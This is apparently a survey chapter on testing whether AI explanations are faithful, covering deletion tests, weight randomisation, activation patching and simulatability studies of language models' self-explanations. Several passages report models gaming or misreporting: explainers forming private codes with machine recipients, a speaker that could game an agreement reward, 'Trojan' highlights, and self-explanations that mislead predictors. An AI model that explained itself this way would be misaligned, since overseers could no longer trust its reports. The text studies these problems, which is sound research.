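Deleting words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's confidence may fall because the text no longer makes sense, whichever words are missing. A comparison with random highlights helps separate this effect from the loss of words the model relied on. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison for each dataset. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, random highlights had a sufficiency score of 0.487, where lower is better. Gradient-based highlights, which use the output's sensitivity to each word, did only slightly better at 0.472, and attention-based highlights did worse than random at 0.583.

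Basu and Chakraborty developed the comparison into a statistical test. They keep the highlighted words, alter all the others, and measure how much of the model's confidence remains. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The "win rate" is the share of random sets that preserve less confidence than the highlighted words do.

They also correct for what the model would say about an empty input:

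retained confidence = (score with the highlighted words − score when empty) ÷ (score on the full input − score when empty)

This can make the chest pain highlight look much worse than its sufficiency score of 0.05 did. If the model gives "no heart disease" a probability of 0.80 for a blank record, perhaps because most patients in its training data were healthy, then the full record raises that probability by 0.10, to 0.90, while the highlighted words alone raise it by half as much, to 0.85.

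The result also depends on how the evaluator alters the other words. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a highlighting method picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The win rate was 92 percent when they deleted the remaining words and 68 percent when they replaced them with words from other texts. For one model on the sentence task, switching from deletion to replacement lowered the win rate of attention highlights from 86 percent to 43 percent, which is worse than chance, while another model stayed at about 77 percent. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the switch moved five across 55 percent, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both versions and putting more trust in results that agree.

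They also applied their test and ordinary comprehensiveness to the steps in models' chains of thought. The two gave different results in 44 percent of cases, and ordinary comprehensiveness was more favourable to the explanation in 49 of the 53 disagreements. The percentage depends on cut-offs they chose, but the imbalance suggests that comprehensiveness without a random comparison is too generous.

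Other researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing the model. ROAR, a 2019 method, retrains the model on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed, and the more recent F-Fidelity adjusts an existing model to handle damaged inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity no longer tests the model people actually use, which is the one an auditor needs to know about.

### Scrambling the model's weights

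An older check tests the explanation method rather than a single explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to maps that colour the parts of a picture by their supposed influence on the model's output. At the time, researchers often chose between methods by how good the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Scrambling the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change.

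Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the test because their maps did not change when the network was randomized. Their maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps did change. Two other methods gave mixed results. A bird was still visible in their maps after much of the network was randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative influences no longer resembled the original.

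In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same for both networks, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

An explanation method that fails these tests is suspect, but passing them is only weak evidence that its explanations are true of the model. A formula that turned the weights into arbitrary scores would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did. The outcome also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use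 the layer-by-layer version, for instance on a new image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It takes little compute and can catch a method that ignores the model.

### Changing activations inside the network

Some explanations describe a mechanism, for example that a certain group of activations rises with age and pushes the output towards "heart disease". Deleting words from the record can show that age matters, but not that it matters through this group. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that investigators can intervene on a network at any point and as precisely as they like, which scientists who study natural systems can rarely do. A common way to use this is activation patching:

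1. Run the model on the record of the man at 65 and save the values of the group.
2. Run it on the record of the same man in his forties, but overwrite the group with the saved values.
3. See whether the answer moves from "no" towards "yes".
4. Do the reverse, putting the younger man's values into the older man's run.
5. Repeat the procedure with other groups of the same size, chosen at random.

Suppose the model gives "heart disease" a probability of 0.10 for the younger man, 0.80 for the older one, and 0.60 in the overwritten run. The group then accounts for (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 71 percent, of the difference. If overwriting random groups barely changes the answer, this result is good evidence that much of the effect of age passes through the group.

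This result is weaker evidence about what the group represents. The activations might track general frailty, which the model infers from age. To test this, the investigator could keep the age fixed, add a history of falls to the record, and check whether the group's activations change. An intervention can also create a combination of activations that no real record would produce, a problem that deleting words also raises.

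A negative result can also mislead, because networks sometimes have backup components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified components that copy the right name, "Mary", into the output. When they switched these off, others took over, and the model could still do the task.

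Activation tests matter most when an explanation gives the right outputs but may get the steps wrong. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, such an explanation is behaviourally faithful but may not be explanatorily faithful. The rule about patients under 55 had this problem, because the network actually added up a risk score. Testing more records can't reveal the error if the rule agrees with the network on every one. But the rule implies a sudden switch at 55, so an investigator can test it by gradually raising the network's internal value for age. If the risk score climbs steadily from 45 to 65, the rule misdescribes the steps.

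*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which an explanation's scores for all parts of the input must add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a reference input. Some methods calculate their scores to meet this condition, so they always pass. If the difference is 0.40, an explanation that gives 0.30 to the type of pain and 0.10 to age passes, and so does one that gives all 0.40 to cholesterol.

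### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed how researchers tested faithfulness and found that the tests relied on three assumptions, which the researchers had often left unstated. The last column gives examples of these assumptions for the heart disease model.

| Assumption | Tests that rely on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. | Checking whether a stand-in model gives the same answers as the original, or whether two models with the same answers get the same explanation | One model adds up a risk score, and another looks up the same answers in a table. |
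| **Prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | Changing the input slightly and checking that the explanation stays the same when the answer does | Two similar men get a "no", one because of his type of pain and the other because of his heart trace. |
| **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. | Deleting or isolating the highlighted words | Age affects the answer only when the pain is non-anginal. |

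Jacovi and Goldberg described these assumptions without endorsing them all. The model assumption is incompatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction because it rules out two models giving the same answers by different steps. A mismatch in outputs still shows that a stand-in model doesn't work like the original, but a perfect match does not prove that it does.

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, rely on something like the prediction assumption when they call stability a prerequisite for faithfulness. By stability they mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Hase and Shen argue that it is a mistake to demand this in general, because if a tiny change in the input alters the model's behaviour, the explanation should reflect that. The two positions are easier to reconcile if evaluators require stability only where the model's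 output is also stable, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's formulation.

Linearity is a doubtful assumption for medical records, whose parts rarely act independently. *CID* (2025), which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare explanation methods on heart disease and diabetes data, notes that interactions between features can make the predicted probability rise and fall instead of moving steadily in one direction. Deleting several words together captures some of these interactions, but the total change in the prediction doesn't show which words interacted.

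Jacovi and Goldberg called for judging faithfulness by degree because many papers declared a method unfaithful after finding a single counterexample, which a determined critic can always do. They suggested measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. A highlighting method might be reliable for film reviews but not for medical records, or for younger patients but not for those near the age at which the model's answer changes. This would help the doctor more than a general verdict on the method, because she could learn which patients' highlights to distrust.

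### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that all three assumptions fail for language models. They concluded that existing tests, many of which alter the input and compare the outputs, are unsuitable for the explanations these models write about themselves. The paper is an opinion piece with no new experiments, but it draws on a good deal of published evidence.

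They argue against the model assumption on the grounds that the same language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice. Comparing one run before a deletion with one run after it therefore proves little. This is a strong objection to careless testing, but evaluators can repeat the runs. If the model answers "no" 19 times out of 20 for the man in his forties and 3 times out of 20 for the same man at 65, chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. Evaluators can also compare the model's probabilities directly where they are available.

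Herrewijnen and colleagues cite language models' sensitivity to wording as an argument against the prediction assumption. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a change after deleting "non-anginal chest pain" may have little to do with what the words mean. An evaluator can estimate this effect by making several edits that should not matter, such as removing commas or rephrasing "normal cholesterol", and checking whether the deletion changes the answer much more often than these edits do. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want evaluators to measure sensitivity to wording separately. If harmless edits change the answer as often as the deletion does, the evaluator has no evidence that the explanation is right, but she has learned that the doctor should not rely on the model.

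Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against the linearity assumption on the grounds that a language model may ignore the input and answer from knowledge it stored during training. For example, some models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. But Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such a result can itself be evidence against an explanation. If the explanation attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the test has worked as intended by showing that those words were not the true basis for the answer.

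If a model gives the same answer after words are removed from a record, it did not need those words to reach that answer. The words may still have contributed to the original answer, because the model may have guessed them from the rest of the record or had a second reason that was enough on its own.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also raise two practical problems. Altered text can provoke a refusal, which evaluators should record as a missing result, not a changed answer. If a language model writes the altered records, they may contain patterns that the tested model picks up. People could write some of the records instead, or evaluators could use records of real patients who differ in only a few respects. These problems also affect tests that add something to the input, such as a hint in the prompt.

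Despite their objections, Herrewijnen and colleagues still consider faithfulness necessary, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act. Their objections are best read as a list of controls that a test of a language model should include.

### How far different measures agree

Even well-controlled tests can give conflicting results because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

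Another hypothetical patient's record reads "non-anginal pain, normal heart trace, high cholesterol, now treated". The model gives "no heart disease" 0.90. One explanation highlights "non-anginal pain" and the other highlights "now treated".

| Highlighted words | Without them | With only them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "non-anginal pain" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
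| "now treated" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Deleting the type of pain changes the prediction little, because the normal heart trace is also reassuring. Deleting "now treated" changes it more, because the patient's high cholesterol then appears untreated, but the phrase means almost nothing by itself. The second explanation therefore scores better on comprehensiveness and the first on sufficiency, and neither measure is wrong.

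Shanklin and colleagues prove the same about a third measure, infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each part of the input a score. The evaluator makes many small changes to the input, uses the scores to predict how much each change will move the output, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The proofs show that disagreement is possible, but evidence on how often it occurs is mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) compared explanation methods for models that read documents. Five faithfulness measures ranked the methods in similar orders, and a sixth agreed moderately well with them. Two others showed no correlation with the rest and had also proved unreliable at telling the methods apart.

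Tests of written explanations seem to agree less. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two such tests on a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four language models, the tests gave opposite verdicts on 48 percent of the explanations. Two separate coin tosses would disagree half the time, although the chance rate for these tests depends on how many explanations each one passes.

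Scores agree much more closely when researchers alter the input in the same way and change only the formula for calculating the score. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of chains of thought in several languages, compares three ways of scoring the same interventions. The correlation between any two was at least 0.67, and two of the three ranked the outputs almost identically. So the choice of alteration probably matters more than the formula, which fits Basu and Chakraborty's results with deleted and replaced words.

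Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Running several is sensible, but averaging them would hide why they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues instead ask evaluators to specify the claim in the explanation, the comparisons that bear on it, and how to combine the results, and to justify each choice by the setting. They apply this to the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which must list the "principal reasons". They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the purpose of the notice supported some of its choices but not others.

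In the chest pain case, the same approach leads to different tests for different people. An engineer who suspects that the model depends on a stray hospital code should delete the code and check whether the output changes. The doctor wants to know whether the model would still say "no" if the patient were a few years older, so the evaluator should change only the age in the record.

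## Testing whether a recipient can predict the model from an explanation

A faithful explanation should help a person or another model predict what the explained model will do. Evaluators can test this without access to the weights by comparing the recipient's predictions with the model's actual answers. But a recipient can predict correctly even when the explanation is wrong, so the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator asks.

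### Explaining as a game

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) turned the idea into a game with three players. A classifier assigns a text to a category, such as "positive review". An explainer sees the text and the classifier's output, and sometimes its internals, and picks a few words from the text as a message. A layperson receives those words in no particular order and guesses the classifier's output. The guess counts as right if it matches that output, even when the classifier is wrong.

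communication success rate = (1/*N*) Σₙ [ *C*(*x*ₙ) = *L*(*E*(*x*ₙ, *C*(*x*ₙ))) ]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, so the formula gives the share of the *N* texts on which the layperson guessed right.

In the first experiments, the layperson was a linear model trained to guess the classifier's prediction from the messages. Treviso and Martins chose a simple model because a more powerful one might do well even with bad messages. With ten-word messages from film reviews, the layperson guessed right 93 percent of the time when the explainer chose words by attention weight, 92 percent when it chose them by erasing words in turn, and 86 percent when it used gradients. When the ten words were chosen at random, the layperson guessed right 67 percent of the time.

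Random words did much better on news articles, with a 92 percent success rate, because almost any handful of words shows whether an article is about business or world affairs. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the layperson always saw the second sentence in full, and the message came from the first. The layperson guessed right about 74 percent of the time even when the message was empty. A success rate therefore means little until someone compares it with how well the recipient does without the explanation. Very long messages did not help either, because a layperson who receives the whole text is simply classifying it again, and the message contains no information about the classifier.

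Treviso and Martins then replaced the machine layperson with people. Two annotators guessed the classifier's output for 200 film reviews, and two others did the same for 200 sentence pairs. With five words per review, the film review annotators were right 89 percent of the time when the words were selected by attention or by erasure, but only 74 percent when they were selected by gradients.

### Private codes

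The game can also produce new explainers, by training an explainer and a layperson together to succeed as often as possible. But the two could succeed by using a code that doesn't explain the model's answer. Suppose every record begins with the words "male patient". The explainer could highlight "male" whenever the model answers "yes" and "patient" whenever it answers "no". The layperson would learn this code and guess right every time, although neither word affected the model's answer.

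Treviso and Martins took several precautions against such codes. They barred the explainer from using 127 very common words, such as "the", and hid the classifier's output from it most of the time, so that by the end of training it saw the output only 20 percent of the time. They also trained the explainer to imitate the classifier's internals. The quantity that training minimised was

loss = −log *p*(*ŷ* | *m*) + λ‖*h̃* − *h*‖²

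The first term is small when the layperson, given the message *m*, assigns a high probability to the classifier's output *ŷ*. The second is small when the explainer's estimate *h̃* is close to the classifier's average activations *h*. The weight λ was 1.

To see whether a code had formed, they measured the entropy of the chosen words, which is low when the explainer keeps reusing the same few. On film reviews, the other explainers had entropies between 9.1 and 11.4. When the jointly trained explainer always saw the classifier's output, the layperson guessed right 99.9 percent of the time, but the entropy fell to 3.7. If the entropy is in bits, that is equivalent to choosing among 13 equally common words. When the output was hidden most of the time, the entropy was 6.1 and the layperson still guessed right in 98.5 percent of cases. When the explainer never saw the output, the entropy rose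 only to 6.2. Hiding the output therefore can't rule out a code, since an explainer that reads the whole review can usually work out the answer itself.

The test with human annotators was more informative. On film reviews, people who saw the jointly trained explainer's messages, which averaged fewer than three words, guessed right 97 percent of the time, better than with any other explainer. On the sentence task, they guessed right 58 percent of the time and said they were unsure in 65 percent of cases. The machine layperson, which had trained with the explainer, scored 93.5 percent on the same task, so the messages worked well for it but were poor explanations for people. This problem could not be detected from the entropy, which was about as high on this task as for the other explainers.

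When people correctly predict the classifier's output from an explanation, that doesn't prove the classifier relied on the words in it either. For one favourable film review, the whole explanation was "great excellent". Anybody would guess "positive" from that, whatever the classifier had relied on.

### When an explanation gives the answer away

Written explanations often state the model's answer, which researchers call leakage. A recipient who reads "I answered no because the chest pain is non-anginal" learns the answer from the first three words. If the evaluator asks the recipient to predict the output that the explanation accompanies, the recipient will be right even if the stated reason is irrelevant.

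To correct for leaked answers, Peter Hase and colleagues in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) separated explanations that let a recipient guess the answer without seeing the input from those that did not. They measured how much the explanations helped within each group and gave the two groups equal weight. Other researchers delete the answer from the explanation before passing it on, but a remaining word like "excellent" can still reveal it.

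Counterfactual questions mostly avoid the problem. The evaluator tells the recipient the model's answer for the man in his forties and asks what it will answer for the same man at 65. The recipient already knows the first answer, so an explanation that repeats it doesn't help. The explanation has to contain information about how the model treats other records. In principle, an explainer trained for this test could still use a code, with one word for an answer that would stay the same under most changes to the record and another for an answer that a small change could reverse. The code would give the recipient real information about the model, but no reasons for its answers.

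### Simulatability gain

A recipient can often predict the answer to a changed record without any explanation, so evaluators need to subtract what it could already do:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a recipient predicts the model correctly on 70 of 100 changed records, and on 80 once it has the explanation. The gain is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Another recipient might start at 95, and then even a perfect explanation could add only 0.05. To make such cases comparable, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

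normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. The recipient made 30 mistakes without the explanation and 20 with it, perhaps because the explanation corrected 15 mistakes and caused 5 new ones. A score of 1 means the recipient now predicts every answer correctly, 0 means the explanation made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means it reduced accuracy. When the recipient predicts almost perfectly without the explanation, the denominator is tiny and the score becomes unreliable.

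### Eighteen models explaining themselves

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues used this measure on 18 language models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered questions from seven datasets and explained its answers. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and traffic dilemmas. Five models, four of them from the 18, served as predictors. Each predictor received the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicted the model's answer to the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The experiments used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset.

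The changed question was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, except in the traffic dilemmas, which a program generated. Mayne and colleagues chose existing records because editing one feature at a time can produce impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties whose menopause came after 40. They also wanted the changed question to be close enough to the original for the explanation to be relevant. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation includes the claim that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the predictor has to say whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on how the model represents the weight of a dollar bill, which there was no reason to include in the explanation.

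Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate. Depending on the model, the predictors were right 64 to 75 percent of the time without explanations and 70 to 82 percent of the time with them. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for a small Gemma model. Larger models' explanations helped more within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

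Results varied widely around these averages. The normalised gain was 43 percent on the diabetes questions and 6 percent on the traffic dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations scored −30 percent. The explanations also left out much that the predictors could have used. Some answers cannot be predicted, because a model does not always answer the same question in the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 78 percent for one Qwen model and 91 percent for one Gemma model. The actual scores were about 35 percent for both.

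### Where the gain comes from

Part of the improvement came from fewer false predictions that the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. For one predictor, this error rate fell by 17.2 percentage points and overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points. If the models kept their answers in about 63 percent of the records, the drop in this error rate would account for that predictor's whole gain. An explanation could have some of this effect just by making the original answer sound settled, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for the records where the answer changed.

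To test whether any sensible explanation would help, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models'.

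In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put the most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet's put the most weight on her low pay for someone of her age and education. When the record was changed so that she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer from its own explanation, but got it wrong from the other model's explanation.

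Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, an advantage a model has over outsiders in describing itself. That is reasonable, but the other models' explanations still produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore available to an outsider given only the question and the answer. This may be because the models weigh the same facts in similar ways, or because any sensible explanation steadies the predictor's judgment.

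Some explanations made predictions less accurate. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors, after reading it, wrongly predict the model's answer to the changed question. This happened in 6 to 8 percent of cases for the largest models and about 15 percent for the smallest. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the figures also include explanations that failed to correct predictors who were already wrong.

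In their main example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve. The principle in the explanations had not changed, so it can't account for the difference. Each model answered each question only once, so we can't tell how much of the reversal was chance. Across the income questions, though, changing sex, race or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common. In the breast cancer data, such explanations were 1.8 times as common when the changed feature was radiation therapy, which nobody has an obvious motive to hide.

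### Follow-up questions built from Grice's maxims

The choice of counterfactuals can change the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared follow-up questions that language models had made up freely with questions that altered the original in ways suggested by Grice's maxims of conversation. They started from yes/no questions of general knowledge and made four kinds of change:

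| Change | Original question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | Suppose France had a president and no king. Would the president go to Berlin? |
| Replace a key word | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Strengthen or weaken a quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

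The recipients were two language models, one weaker and one stronger, and 28 people. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. No kind of question was best for every explanation and recipient, but the systematic changes generally gave steadier results than freely invented questions. Part of the weaker model's gain may have come from guessing more often when it had an explanation, rather than from understanding. The models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one was right on only 40.5 percent of the questions with added context, which is below chance.

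People gained far less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their comments suggest why some explanations didn't help. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of an irrelevant detail. One noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

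Hong and Roth also found that the language model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60 percent of the time. Every predictor in the larger study by Mayne and colleagues was a language model, so their results show that the explanations contain usable information, but a doctor might learn much less from them.

### Reasoning that other models can follow

Some researchers instead ask the recipient to solve the problem itself with the help of another model's reasoning, and check whether it reaches the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took one model's chain of thought, had another model remove any statement of the answer, and inserted the rest in place of other models' own reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, shared reasoning raised agreement between pairs of models from 25 percent to 66 percent.

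The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 percent of the calculations right with no reasoning text, but only 24 percent when given a much smaller model's reasoning. In a small survey, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement, though the comparison covered only four sources of reasoning. Pal and colleagues' measure shows whether a text leads its readers to a particular conclusion. This is useful for judging explanations as communication, but a text could lead every reader to the same answer without being the reason the first model gave that answer.

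Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used this kind of agreement as a training signal. A "speaker" model writes its reasoning and an answer *a*. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length and pass each fragment to three "listener" models, which continue it to an answer of their own. The speaker's reward is the number of matches:

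reward = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ *a*ᵢⱼ = *a* ]

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the answer that listener *i* reaches from fragment *j*, so the highest possible reward is 9. Using several different listeners makes a private code harder to establish, because a hint that only one of them understands earns little reward. The speaker could still game the reward by stating its answer in the first few lines. A separate test suggests that this did not happen, since the speaker needed more of its reasoning to reach the right answer after training than before.

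Sivakumaran and colleagues assumed that reasoning others can follow will also be more faithful, and tested this by adding a suggested answer to the question. When the suggestion changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the suggestion. Training for agreement alone made a Qwen model acknowledge the suggestion 4.1 percentage points more often on average over four sets of problems, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. They then trained it separately on correct final answers, excluding the reasoning text from this part of the training. The resulting model acknowledged suggestions 2.5 points more often than the original and was 1.8 points more accurate. These results give some support to the assumption, but the effect is small.

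### What a recipient infers from an omission

Treviso and Martins based their game on the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender and a receiver both gain if the receiver works out what the sender knows. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman developed a related theory, now known as the rational speech act model, in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). In this model the speaker picks the message most likely to lead the listener to the truth, and the listener interprets the message knowing that the speaker chose it this way.

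On this view, a good explanation has to help the recipient tell which of the outputs they think possible the model will give. "The patient has chest pain" is true of many patients for whom the model answers "yes" and many for whom it answers "no", so it doesn't help the recipient predict the answer. The same applies to counterfactuals, where the explanation has to help the recipient decide between rules that the model might be following.

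Suppose the doctor considers two rules equally likely. Under the pain rule, the model answers "no" whenever the pain is non-anginal. Under the age rule, the patient must also be under 55. The model in fact follows the age rule. It can give a short explanation, "because the pain is non-anginal", which is true as far as it goes under both rules, or a long one, "because the pain is non-anginal and he is under 55", which is true only under the age rule. Leaving out the refinements of the full theory, the calculation goes like this:

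1. A listener who takes messages literally gives each rule a probability of 1/2 after the short explanation, and gives the age rule a probability of 1 after the long one.
2. A speaker chooses messages in proportion to how well they lead this listener to the right rule. Under the age rule, it gives the short explanation with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. Under the pain rule the short explanation is the only true one, so the probability is 1.
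3. A listener who knows this hears the short explanation and gives the pain rule a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

Before hearing the short explanation, the doctor would have given even odds on a "no" for the same man at 65. Afterward she thinks a "no" is 75 percent likely, but the model answers "yes". Her inference follows Grice's maxim of quantity, yet the explanation made her prediction worse.

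The theory is less useful for highlighted words because, unlike a sentence about the model's rule, they don't state anything that could be true or false. An explainer that picks whichever words best help people predict the output will pick "excellent" for a favourable review even if the classifier relied on the reviewer's name.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Good predictions show that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour on the records in the test. They do not show that the factors it names produced that behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" for every patient of 55 or over and ignores cholesterol, while the explanation says that it answers "yes" when cholesterol is high. Older patients often have higher cholesterol, so the evaluator's 100 test records might look like this:

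| Patient | Number of records | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, normal cholesterol | 45 | No | No |
| 65, high cholesterol | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| 65, normal cholesterol | 5 | No | Yes |
| 45, high cholesterol | 5 | Yes | No |

The explanation names the wrong cause but still predicts 90 of the 100 answers correctly. Its mistake shows only in the last two rows, where every prediction is wrong. If the evaluator used 25 records of each kind, its accuracy would fall to 50 percent. 65-year-olds with normal cholesterol are common enough that the evaluator can use real patients for this test, and reporting their results separately keeps the errors from being lost in the average.

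A doctor could still use the explanation to predict the model's answers for patients like those in the test. But a 65-year-old patient might take medicine to lower his cholesterol and expect the answer to change. His record would then belong in the third row, and the model would still answer "yes".

A true explanation can also fail the test. Suppose the model adds up points for age, type of pain and blood pressure, and the explanation lists them all correctly. A recipient that is bad at arithmetic will still predict poorly. The evaluator can check for this by writing a short program that applies the stated rule. If the program predicts the model's answers and the recipient does not, the explanation is accurate but unsuitable for that recipient. Length may also make an explanation harder to use. In a study by Mayne and colleagues, the Qwen models' chains of thought, which averaged 722 words,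 helped predictors less than the models' 135-word explanations, perhaps because the relevant points were harder to find.

Many explanations are too imprecise to turn into a program. For these, an evaluator can try several recipients and first ask each one a question whose answer follows directly from the explanation, such as which features count towards a "yes". If a recipient gets this wrong, it has not understood the explanation, and its predictions are little evidence of whether the explanation is true. Very capable recipients need less help, so an explanation may improve their predictions less. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted 79 percent of the answers without an explanation and gained 5 percentage points with one, while a Qwen model started at 65 percent and gained 12. A simulatability score therefore depends on the explanation, the recipient and the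 set of questions, and evaluators should report all three.

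## Testing what people understand and how they decide

People can form a false belief from a true explanation. To judge how well an explanation communicates, evaluators have to find out what people think it means and whether it improves their decisions. They can't learn either by asking people whether they like the explanation.

### Causes and intentions

People explain behaviour partly by its causes and partly by the intentions they see behind it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls these causal attribution and social attribution. If a translation program always gives the word "doctor" a masculine form, the cause is a pattern it learned. A user may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no system of beliefs.

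Readers make the same kind of guess about highlights. A reader who sees a few words marked in yellow may suppose that the model summarised the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then picked out supporting evidence. The difference matters because a summary should contain everything needed for the decision, while evidence only has to support it.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that a faithful explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if the model also behaves the way readers assume from seeing it. An explanation can meet this standard without being plausible. For example, a highlighted stray hospital code looks like a bad reason for predicting "no heart disease", but the explanation is aligned if the doctor takes the highlight to mean that the model relied on the code, and the model did rely on it.

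### Two failures of provably faithful highlights

Some models produce highlights as part of making a decision. A selector chooses words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer:

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ( *m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x* )

Here *x* is the text, *m*ₛ(*x*) is the selector's pattern of kept and removed words, ⊙ applies that pattern to the text, and *m*ₚ is the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways such highlights can mislead. Researchers had accepted them as faithful because the predictor provably received only the highlighted words.

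In a *Trojan explanation*, the highlight encodes the answer in a way the reader does not expect. For example, the selector might mark words near the beginning of a record for "yes" and near the end for "no". The predictor could then answer from the position of the words rather than their meaning. This resembles the private codes that can form between an explainer and a machine recipient, except that here the code would produce the model's actual decision.

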